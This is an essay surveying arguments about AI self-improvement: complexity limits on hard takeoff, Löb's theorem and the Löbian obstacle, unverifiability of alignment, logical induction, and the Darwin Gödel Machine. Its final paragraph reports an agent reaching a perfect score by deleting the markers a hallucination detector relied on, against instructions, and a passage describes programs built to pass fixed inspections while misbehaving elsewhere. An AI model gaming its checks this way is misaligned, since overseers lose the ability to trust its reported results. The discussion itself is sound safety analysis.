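Fidika called the task a type of Gödel sentence, and a theorem supports the comparison. According to an article in Inference, an N-bit system of axioms can't prove that any string of more than N bits is incompressible.

Another SL4 member, Marc Geddes, had suggested asking only for a string that is *probably* right. Fidika replied that this fails for the same reason. The AI could run every shorter program for longer and longer, cross out each string that one of them prints, and keep the first surviving string as its best guess, but the string it finally prints will still be wrong.

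The AI's guess does eventually become correct and stay correct. After some finite time, every shorter program that will ever halt has halted, and the first surviving string is the answer. The AI fails because it has to choose for itself when to stop and can't tell when it has reached that point. Fidika noted that a sufficiently complex external mechanism might stop it at the right time.

### From the task to the hard takeoff

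Fidika then let something in the AI's environment propose new designs, each of which the AI accepts or rejects in a finite time. Some design can do the task, since a program could simply contain the answer. Suppose the AI accepts at least one design, and accepts only designs that work.

We can then write a short program G that shows the AI every possible design in order and runs the first one the AI accepts. G prints the right string. But once n is large enough, G, the AI, the task and n again add up to a program shorter than n bits. If G takes 2,000 bits, n = 8,000,003,100 is large enough. This is a contradiction, so no such AI exists. Fidika concluded that an AI can't recognise the upgrade it needs "when it sees one".

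He ruled out only *infallible* recognition. An AI that would accept some bad designs could still, by luck, see a good one first.

Finally, Fidika argued that a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself from modest to vastly superhuman ability in a very short time, is impossible. An AI can't supply the missing complexity itself, he argued, so it has to rely on feedback from its environment to choose between upgrades, and that feedback takes time. He also suggested a less ambitious alternative, which was to build an AI for a broad class of problems such as NP, whose solutions are easy to check. In his own task, by contrast, he said that whoever asks for the string apparently has no way to verify the answer.

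That concession undermines most of the argument, because the AI can check for itself whether a proof is valid, whether a chip design runs faster in simulation, or whether a new version of its code passes a test. Fidika's argument requires a task whose answers nobody can check, and he gave no reason to think that an AI's progress depends on such tasks.

### Complexity is a poor measure of capability

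People can't do the task either, as Fidika said himself ("Yes Penrose, that INCLUDES humans"). A brilliant program of 8 billion bits and a useless one of the same length are both certain to fail at the same n, so if this is a ceiling, it is the same for both and doesn't measure how much they differ in ability.

Yudkowsky answered the general form of the argument in *Complexity and Intelligence* (November 2008), using the halting problem instead of incompressible strings. A program that solves the halting problem for every program up to size N must have a complexity of about N or more. Complexity therefore sets an upper limit on what a program can solve, but making a program more complex doesn't necessarily let it solve more. Yudkowsky wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if a 500-state machine solved the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states.

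He also pointed out that very simple programs can produce very capable things. If a 400-bit program with unlimited memory simulated a universe in which life evolved and built a civilisation spanning galaxies, the civilisation and everything it had learned would have a complexity of 400 bits. By this measure, a single human brain is far more complex than the civilisation, because it takes more than 400 bits to specify that particular brain.

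Many people assume that a smarter program must be more complex. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, asks whether any system can invent "a more capable and so a more complex system", and calls this the fundamental open problem of the field. A later Twitter thread made the same assumption, and *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and answers it on LessWrong. The thread's argument was that intelligence is the ability to predict the world, that better prediction requires a more complex program, and that no program can therefore write a better predictor than itself. The reply was that a bad predictor can be extremely complex, because describing it means describing all its particular mistakes. One commenter compared two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One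 stores a hundred data points and joins them with straight lines, while the other uses the formula for a parabola and is both shorter and more accurate.

A machine can build one slightly more complex than itself. On SL4 in June 2008, Peter de Blanc described a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in the copy. Only finitely many machines are as simple as the first or simpler, so some descendant must be more complex. The increase is tiny (the millionth copy's number takes only about 20 bits), and the copies are no smarter than the original.

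The measure also ignores time. Two programs can have the same complexity even if one answers in a second and the other takes a billion years, and most people would call going from the slow one to the fast one an improvement. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked SL4 for a model of agents that improve without outside information. When Mahoney offered one that September, a member called Denis replied that improvement could mean solving the same problems with less time and memory, which is possible without outside information.

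And few AIs are likely to run without outside input. Fidika accepted that a large random input could give the AI a chance of printing the right string. If the task were to print *any* incompressible string, n coin flips would usually come very close, while every sufficiently short program without outside input would fail, so the task wouldn't measure intelligence.

Yudkowsky also warned in his essay that a stream of random bits from outside would raise an AI's complexity without teaching it any mathematics, and that if a light in the sky flashed the answers to the halting problem, the AI would have to take them on faith. He conceded to the sceptics that a self-improving mind with no senses does face a real limit. It shouldn't be able to work out, for instance, the longest time a 100-state machine can run before halting. But he thought this limit was beyond anything an almost unimaginably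 large civilisation could do.

The remaining claim is that the delay rules out a hard takeoff. An AI with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can take in 8 billion bits, the size of its whole program in the example above, in eight seconds. Useful feedback may come much more slowly, particularly when the AI has to wait for a laboratory experiment or a factory. The length of that wait is an empirical question and can't be determined from Fidika's mathematics.

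### Do humans escape the limit?

In 2005, Schmidhuber addressed the worry about Gödel in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*. He granted that one can construct environments in which his machine never proves any rewrite worthwhile, even with unlimited computing power. But he didn't think this was a reason to worry, because if no proof of a rewrite's value exists, "humans cannot do much either".

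That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks incompleteness holds back machines but not people. It is less convincing as a defence of the Gödel machine, because people often adopt unproved improvements after trying them out, and the machine isn't allowed to.

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that humans escape the limit that incompleteness puts on machines. For any consistent formal system, a person can supposedly see that its Gödel sentence is true, though the system can't prove it, so human thought can't be mechanical. This is the ceiling argument's inference applied to machines in general. In his note, Shalizi accepts that the conclusion would follow if people could obtain results that machines can't, but finds no evidence that they can. To see that a system's Gödel sentence is true, we have to know that the system is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident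 that PA is consistent, but nobody knows this about a system as complicated as a human mind.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A paper at the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing draws a more careful conclusion from similar mathematics. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that an AI system can't have all three of the properties in their title. They define them strictly:

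- *Accurate* means that the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- *Trusted* means that some group of people assume it is accurate.
- *Human-level* means that it can solve every single problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their main example is the task of deciding whether a program halts on every input. For any AI system A, they construct a program D that takes another program P and a record of A's reasoning about P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, D runs P on the same pair of inputs and returns an output different from P's. Otherwise, D halts immediately.

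If A is accurate, D always halts, because D runs P only when A has correctly reported that P always halts. But A can't report this about D. If it did, we could give D its own code and the record of that verdict, and D would keep running itself on the same inputs forever, making the verdict false. So A has to output "don't know", even though anyone who assumes A is accurate can prove in a few lines that D halts.

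The result also holds for tasks with a time limit, where A needs nearly all the allowed steps to settle a question that has a short proof. A similar result holds for systems that give probabilities, provided they always finish and their probabilities are roughly right.

This limits capability, but only narrowly. There is a problem A can't solve, but D is a trap built for A, and another accurate AI that trusts A could answer correctly. People can fall into the same kind of trap. Everyone except Alice can say without contradiction that "Alice will never assert this sentence" is true. If missing one problem is enough to fall short of human level, then Alice falls short of it too. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their results concern the worst case, and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Training a new version of A to handle D doesn't remove the limit, because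 the new version has its own trap, but nothing in the proof prevents each version from being much better than the last.

### Can anyone certify the next version?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is about verification and starts from Rice's theorem (1953). If a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has it. Safety is such a property when it is defined by a program's outputs.

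The paper treats self-modification as a fixed rule that turns any program into its next version. The new version's behaviour must depend only on the old version's behaviour, and the rule must make at least one safe program unsafe. The program that never outputs anything must count as unsafe and stay unsafe. Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will keep its status, safe or unsafe, after the next rewrite.

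Gumbau Mezquita then claims that no algorithm can decide whether a program *already known to be safe* will stay safe. This doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rewriting rule removes its output for every input except 0. A safe program therefore always becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct. The undecidable question in this example is whether the program was safe to begin with.

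The claim is true for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 to question 0, and each new version answers question n the way the old one answered question n + 1. A safe program then stays safe only if it answers 0 to question 1, and no algorithm can decide, for every safe program, whether it gives that answer.

Even where the claim holds, it is about a single algorithm that has to judge every program. A designer needs to verify only one program, and can choose one that comes with a proof. The designer can also restrict the rule so that rewrites may change anything except the answer to question 0. A safe program will then stay safe through any number of rewrites. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this remedy but counts it as a loss of generality, and holds that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have its safety certified in advance. The restricted rule is a counterexample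 to that general claim, since everything else about the program can keep changing.

The paper has a similar result about testing. Suppose an inspector checks a finite set of inputs, chosen in advance, and passes every program that behaves well on them. Someone who knows the set can write a series of programs that pass every inspection and misbehave on all other inputs. These programs could be extremely capable, and the inspector could not tell that they were unsafe.

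## Trusting one's own reasoning without a proof

Nobody has proved that human reasoning is reliable, yet people learn, invent things and correct their mistakes. Michael Roy Ames made roughly this point on SL4 in October 2004, in reply to Yudkowsky. People accept a reasonable level of doubt and move on to the next question, while the Gödel machine gets into trouble because it requires complete proof from fixed axioms. Ames suggested that designers could choose a very small level of doubt for the AI to tolerate. The AI should also check its ideas against the outside world, because a change can follow from the axioms and still be useless in practice.

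This is a good reply to the claim that Löb's theorem limits capability. A program that tries out a faster sorting routine, and keeps it if it works, doesn't need a proof of its own soundness. But Ames didn't explain how a program should work out how much to doubt a successor's reasoning, and small doubts add up over many rewrites. The AI also can't check a successor's future decisions against the world before handing over control.

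Letting the AI be inconsistent, as Ben Goertzel suggested, doesn't solve this problem. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent system can prove that PA is consistent, but it can also prove every other claim. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to survive a contradiction as people do. Someone persuaded that 2 + 2 = 5 wouldn't conclude that Gertrude Stein is Queen of England. But he thought a contradiction always indicates a mistake.

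### Examining a mind with the same mind

Yudkowsky gave a fuller account of trust without proof in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, posted on 8 July 2008. It starts from the old philosophical problem of how to justify our beliefs. We expect the Sun to rise tomorrow because it always has, but this assumes that the future will resemble the past, which needs its own justification. If every justification needs another, the chain never ends, but if we may stop at an assumption, it isn't clear why we can't assume whatever we like.

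Probability theory doesn't remove the problem. Suppose we draw nine balls from an urn and get three red and six white. If we started out believing that every fixed chance of drawing red was equally likely, the probability that the next ball is red is (3 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 4/11. If we started out believing that the urn held ten red balls and ten white ones, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the probability is 7/11. The same evidence supports opposite bets, depending on what we believed before the first draw, which is called the prior.

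A way of thinking can endorse itself and still be hopeless. For example, a mind could have a prior on which the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. Such a mind could justify keeping a rule that always fails on the grounds that the rule has never worked before.

Yudkowsky responded by continuing to question his own mind while accepting that he had to use that mind to do it. He asked how well his brain worked in practice and whether natural selection was likely to have produced a brain that could reason. He admitted that this was circular, since he relied on past experience to justify relying on past experience. But he distinguished it from declaring an assumption beyond question. Someone who keeps examining an assumption may find evidence against it and drop it, even if they used the assumption to find that evidence.

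He contrasted this with a sheet of paper that reads "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and then gives the mass of a helium atom as 20 grams. The first sentence gives us no reason to believe the second, because nothing connects the writing on the paper to the mass of helium. We have at least a plausible explanation of how a brain's beliefs came to match the world.

The essay mentions neither Löb's theorem nor AI. Yudkowsky connected it to Löb's theorem on 19 August in *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, which he presented as a follow-up to this essay and the Cartoon Guide. He compared PA with two extensions. PA+1, which is PA(1) in Fallenstein's game, adds the assumption that PA's theorems are true. Self-PA adds the same assumption about its own theorems, so it is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

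He illustrated the difference with calculators. An ordinary calculator works out 2 + 3 and answers 5. A second calculator works out "what do I answer when someone presses 2 + 3?", and any answer it gives is correct, even 54. A third works out what the first calculator answers and gets 5. PA+1 is like the third calculator, and Self-PA is like the second.

Yudkowsky concluded that one should trust a thought because it follows specific trustworthy rules, never just because one thinks it. He noted that humans are not formal systems and allowed that the theorem might not apply to them directly. He also suspected that using induction to argue for induction may be valid. He wanted to explain his view of ethics, and his essay the next day, *No License To Be Human*, applied the same distinction to it. On that view, a particular moral argument can justify an action in a way that the mere fact that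 humans tend to act that way cannot.

The 2008 essays mostly don't address the formal problem. The Gödel machine needed a proof that whatever its successor proves is true, and the essays don't supply one or show how to do without it. Instead, they question whether a reasoner needs that kind of proof. PA's long record without a known error is a reason to trust it, though not a proof, and a mind that can use such reasons doesn't face the same obstacle as the Gödel machine. But to build a program that reasons this way, we would need exact rules for how much it should trust its own conclusions, and those rules could lead to paradoxes of their own.

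### Probability in place of proof

Paul Christiano tried to supply such rules at a workshop run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. Yudkowsky announced the result in March 2013 in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. No consistent system of the usual kind can define truth for its own sentences, but Christiano thought a system might be able to describe its own probabilities.

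Write P(φ) for the probability that the system gives a sentence φ, and P('φ') for the expression inside its language that refers to that probability. Christiano's reflection principle is:

**If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.**

So a system that gives φ a probability of 0.7 is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or within any narrower range around 0.7, but it can't be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7. One reply under the announcement compared this to programming, where exact comparisons between decimal numbers are unreliable.

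This small uncertainty avoids the paradox. An example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." It is true if you assign it 29% and false if you assign it 30%. A system that could access its exact probability could work out whether the sentence was true, and would then have to change its answer. Christiano's system assigns the sentence a probability of 30%, but it also assigns a 30% chance that the exact figure is a tiny bit lower. That is the right probability for the sentence, because the sentence is true in exactly that case.

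But a system can know its own probabilities without trusting them. We would like it to accept that any statement it gives a probability of at least 30% is at least 30% likely to be true. The same sentence is a counterexample, because it is certainly false if its probability is 30% or more.

A reader found a related problem in decision-making. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when the agent gives G a probability below 10%. Action A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B always pays 5. The agent gives G a probability of 10%, so A should be worth about 9. Yet the principle lets the agent be sure it will choose B while believing that G would probably be true if it chose A. The agent then values A at less than 5 and chooses B, just as it expected. The principle does too little to constrain an agent's beliefs about actions it is sure it won't take.

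Yudkowsky said that the Löbian obstacle remained. The proof showed that suitable probabilities exist but gave no way to compute them, and nobody had worked out how a self-modifying agent would use them.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found logical induction, a method that a computer can in principle use to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The method treats the probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. Each day a program sets the prices, while another process slowly lists the theorems of a system such as PA. The program is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. If a program kept making an easily recognised mistake in its prices, some strategy could do that, so a logical inductor eventually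 stops making such mistakes.

As n grows, such a program becomes almost certain that PA has no contradiction with a proof of n symbols or fewer. It never becomes certain that PA has no contradiction at all, which PA can't prove either. It also comes to trust its own later prices. If it supposes that its future price for a statement will be above 70 cents, its present estimate becomes about 70% or more. Garrabrant and colleagues had to blur the threshold slightly to deal with sentences like the 30% one.

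LessWrong's wiki page *Löb's theorem* says the obstacle was a major focus for MIRI from about 2011 to 2016 and became "much less important" after the discovery of logical induction. The page gives no argument for this, but I think it is partly right. Logical induction shows that a reasoner can have well-founded confidence in its future beliefs without proving itself sound, which makes such confidence much less mysterious.

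"Logical Induction" doesn't show that an agent can safely approve a successor. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The trust it describes is in the same program's later probabilities, while a self-modifying AI would have to judge a different program. The guarantees also concern only beliefs, and an agent with accurate beliefs can still have bad goals.

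### Do real systems run into the obstacle?

Some AI researchers doubted that the obstacle would ever matter in practice. The fullest debate took place in November 2013 in the comments on *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a LessWrong post by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. The main critic was Jacob Steinhardt ("jsteinhardt"), a Stanford graduate student who worked on program verification. Benja Fallenstein ("Benya") replied to him.

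Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem, and he saw no reason why AIs should be different. He also noted that programmers routinely prove facts about programs, although no algorithm can do this for every program. A verifier can return "yes", "no" or "unsure", and an AI that gets "unsure" for one modification can try another that is easier to check.

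He also sketched how this might work. Suppose an AI is going to replace the part of its code that chooses actions, and must show that the new version will eventually do better and keep doing better. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every possible move from one group to another. This would reduce the question to one about a finite diagram, which a computer can check completely. Or the AI could require every modification to come with a proof that it is safe.

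Fallenstein replied that MIRI's problem starts with this last rule, not with safe programs that nobody can prove safe. In a chain of AIs where each builds the next, the first can't study the design of the millionth, which a much cleverer AI will have built on principles the first doesn't understand. The first AI therefore has to argue in general terms that the whole chain is safe because each AI builds only what it has proved safe. That argument moves from "it has a proof" to "it is true", which is the step Löb's theorem blocks. Fallenstein added that Steinhardt seemed happy to use this step himself when he judged the first AI to be safe.

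I think Fallenstein is right about the logic, and program analysis doesn't answer the point.

Steinhardt's doubts have more force on the separate question of whether a real AI would need such an argument. He complained that the case for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract and that MIRI had produced no concrete example of a realistic system that runs into it. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, arguing that nobody could yet write down a realistic self-rewriting AI.

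In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013) a few months earlier, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein had explained why proof seemed necessary. A practical AI would reason mostly with probabilities, but it might rewrite itself billions of times, and its goals would have to survive every rewrite. Over a billion rewrites, a risk of one in 100 billion each time adds up to about 1%. The only way Fallenstein knew to be that confident about a new design was a computer-checked proof. The AI could prove how its code behaves on an ideal computer, then use probabilities to deal with faults in real hardware.

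Muehlhauser asked Fallenstein about an alternative Steinhardt had suggested, a statistical tool called a martingale, which can limit the total risk by making failures occur together. In Yudkowsky's earlier example of 100 rewrites with a 1% risk each, the total risk would stay at 1% if the failures all happened in the same 1% of cases. Fallenstein accepted that this allows somewhat larger risks at some steps, but thought most steps would still need extreme confidence. The AI couldn't get that confidence from experiments, because it can't simulate what a far more powerful descendant will do after spreading through the solar system.

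People change their opinions without redesigning their brains, so their example doesn't show that ordinary reasoning is good enough for self-modification. But the figure of billions of rewrites is an assumption. An AI that made a few dozen large changes, with people checking each one, could tolerate much more risk per change. In the thread, Fallenstein asked whether they really disagreed about whether some form of reasoning could resemble human reasoning, not be limited by Löb's theorem, and still be safe enough for a self-modifying AI. Steinhardt said this was essentially right, but neither had an example to settle it.

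Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of the reflection result, but he pointed out that no formal framework yet captured the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He added that people's ability to think this way didn't explain how it works.

### Replacing proofs with tests

Another commenter in the thread wanted an AI to skip verification and run its proposed successors in simulation to see how they behaved. Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues built something close to this in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code, but replaced the proof of improvement with scores on programming tests.

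The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which starts with just one. Each agent consists of a language model, which never changes, and the code around it, such as its tools for editing files. The system repeatedly picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its own code. The system then tests the copy and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. This includes copies that score worse than their parents, because a poor version sometimes leads to a better one later.

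After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. No agent had to prove anything about its successors, so the Löbian obstacle never arose.

Tests give much weaker guarantees than proofs. If a new version passes 200 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate on tests of that kind is below about 1.5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100 billion, we would need about 300 billion tests without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those tested, and the new version may face very different ones.

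An agent can also raise its score without getting better at the task. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked their system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers caught this by reading the code. A mistake like this is easy to undo in an archive of coding agents, because the earlier versions are kept, but an AI that has handed control to its successor may not be able to regain it.
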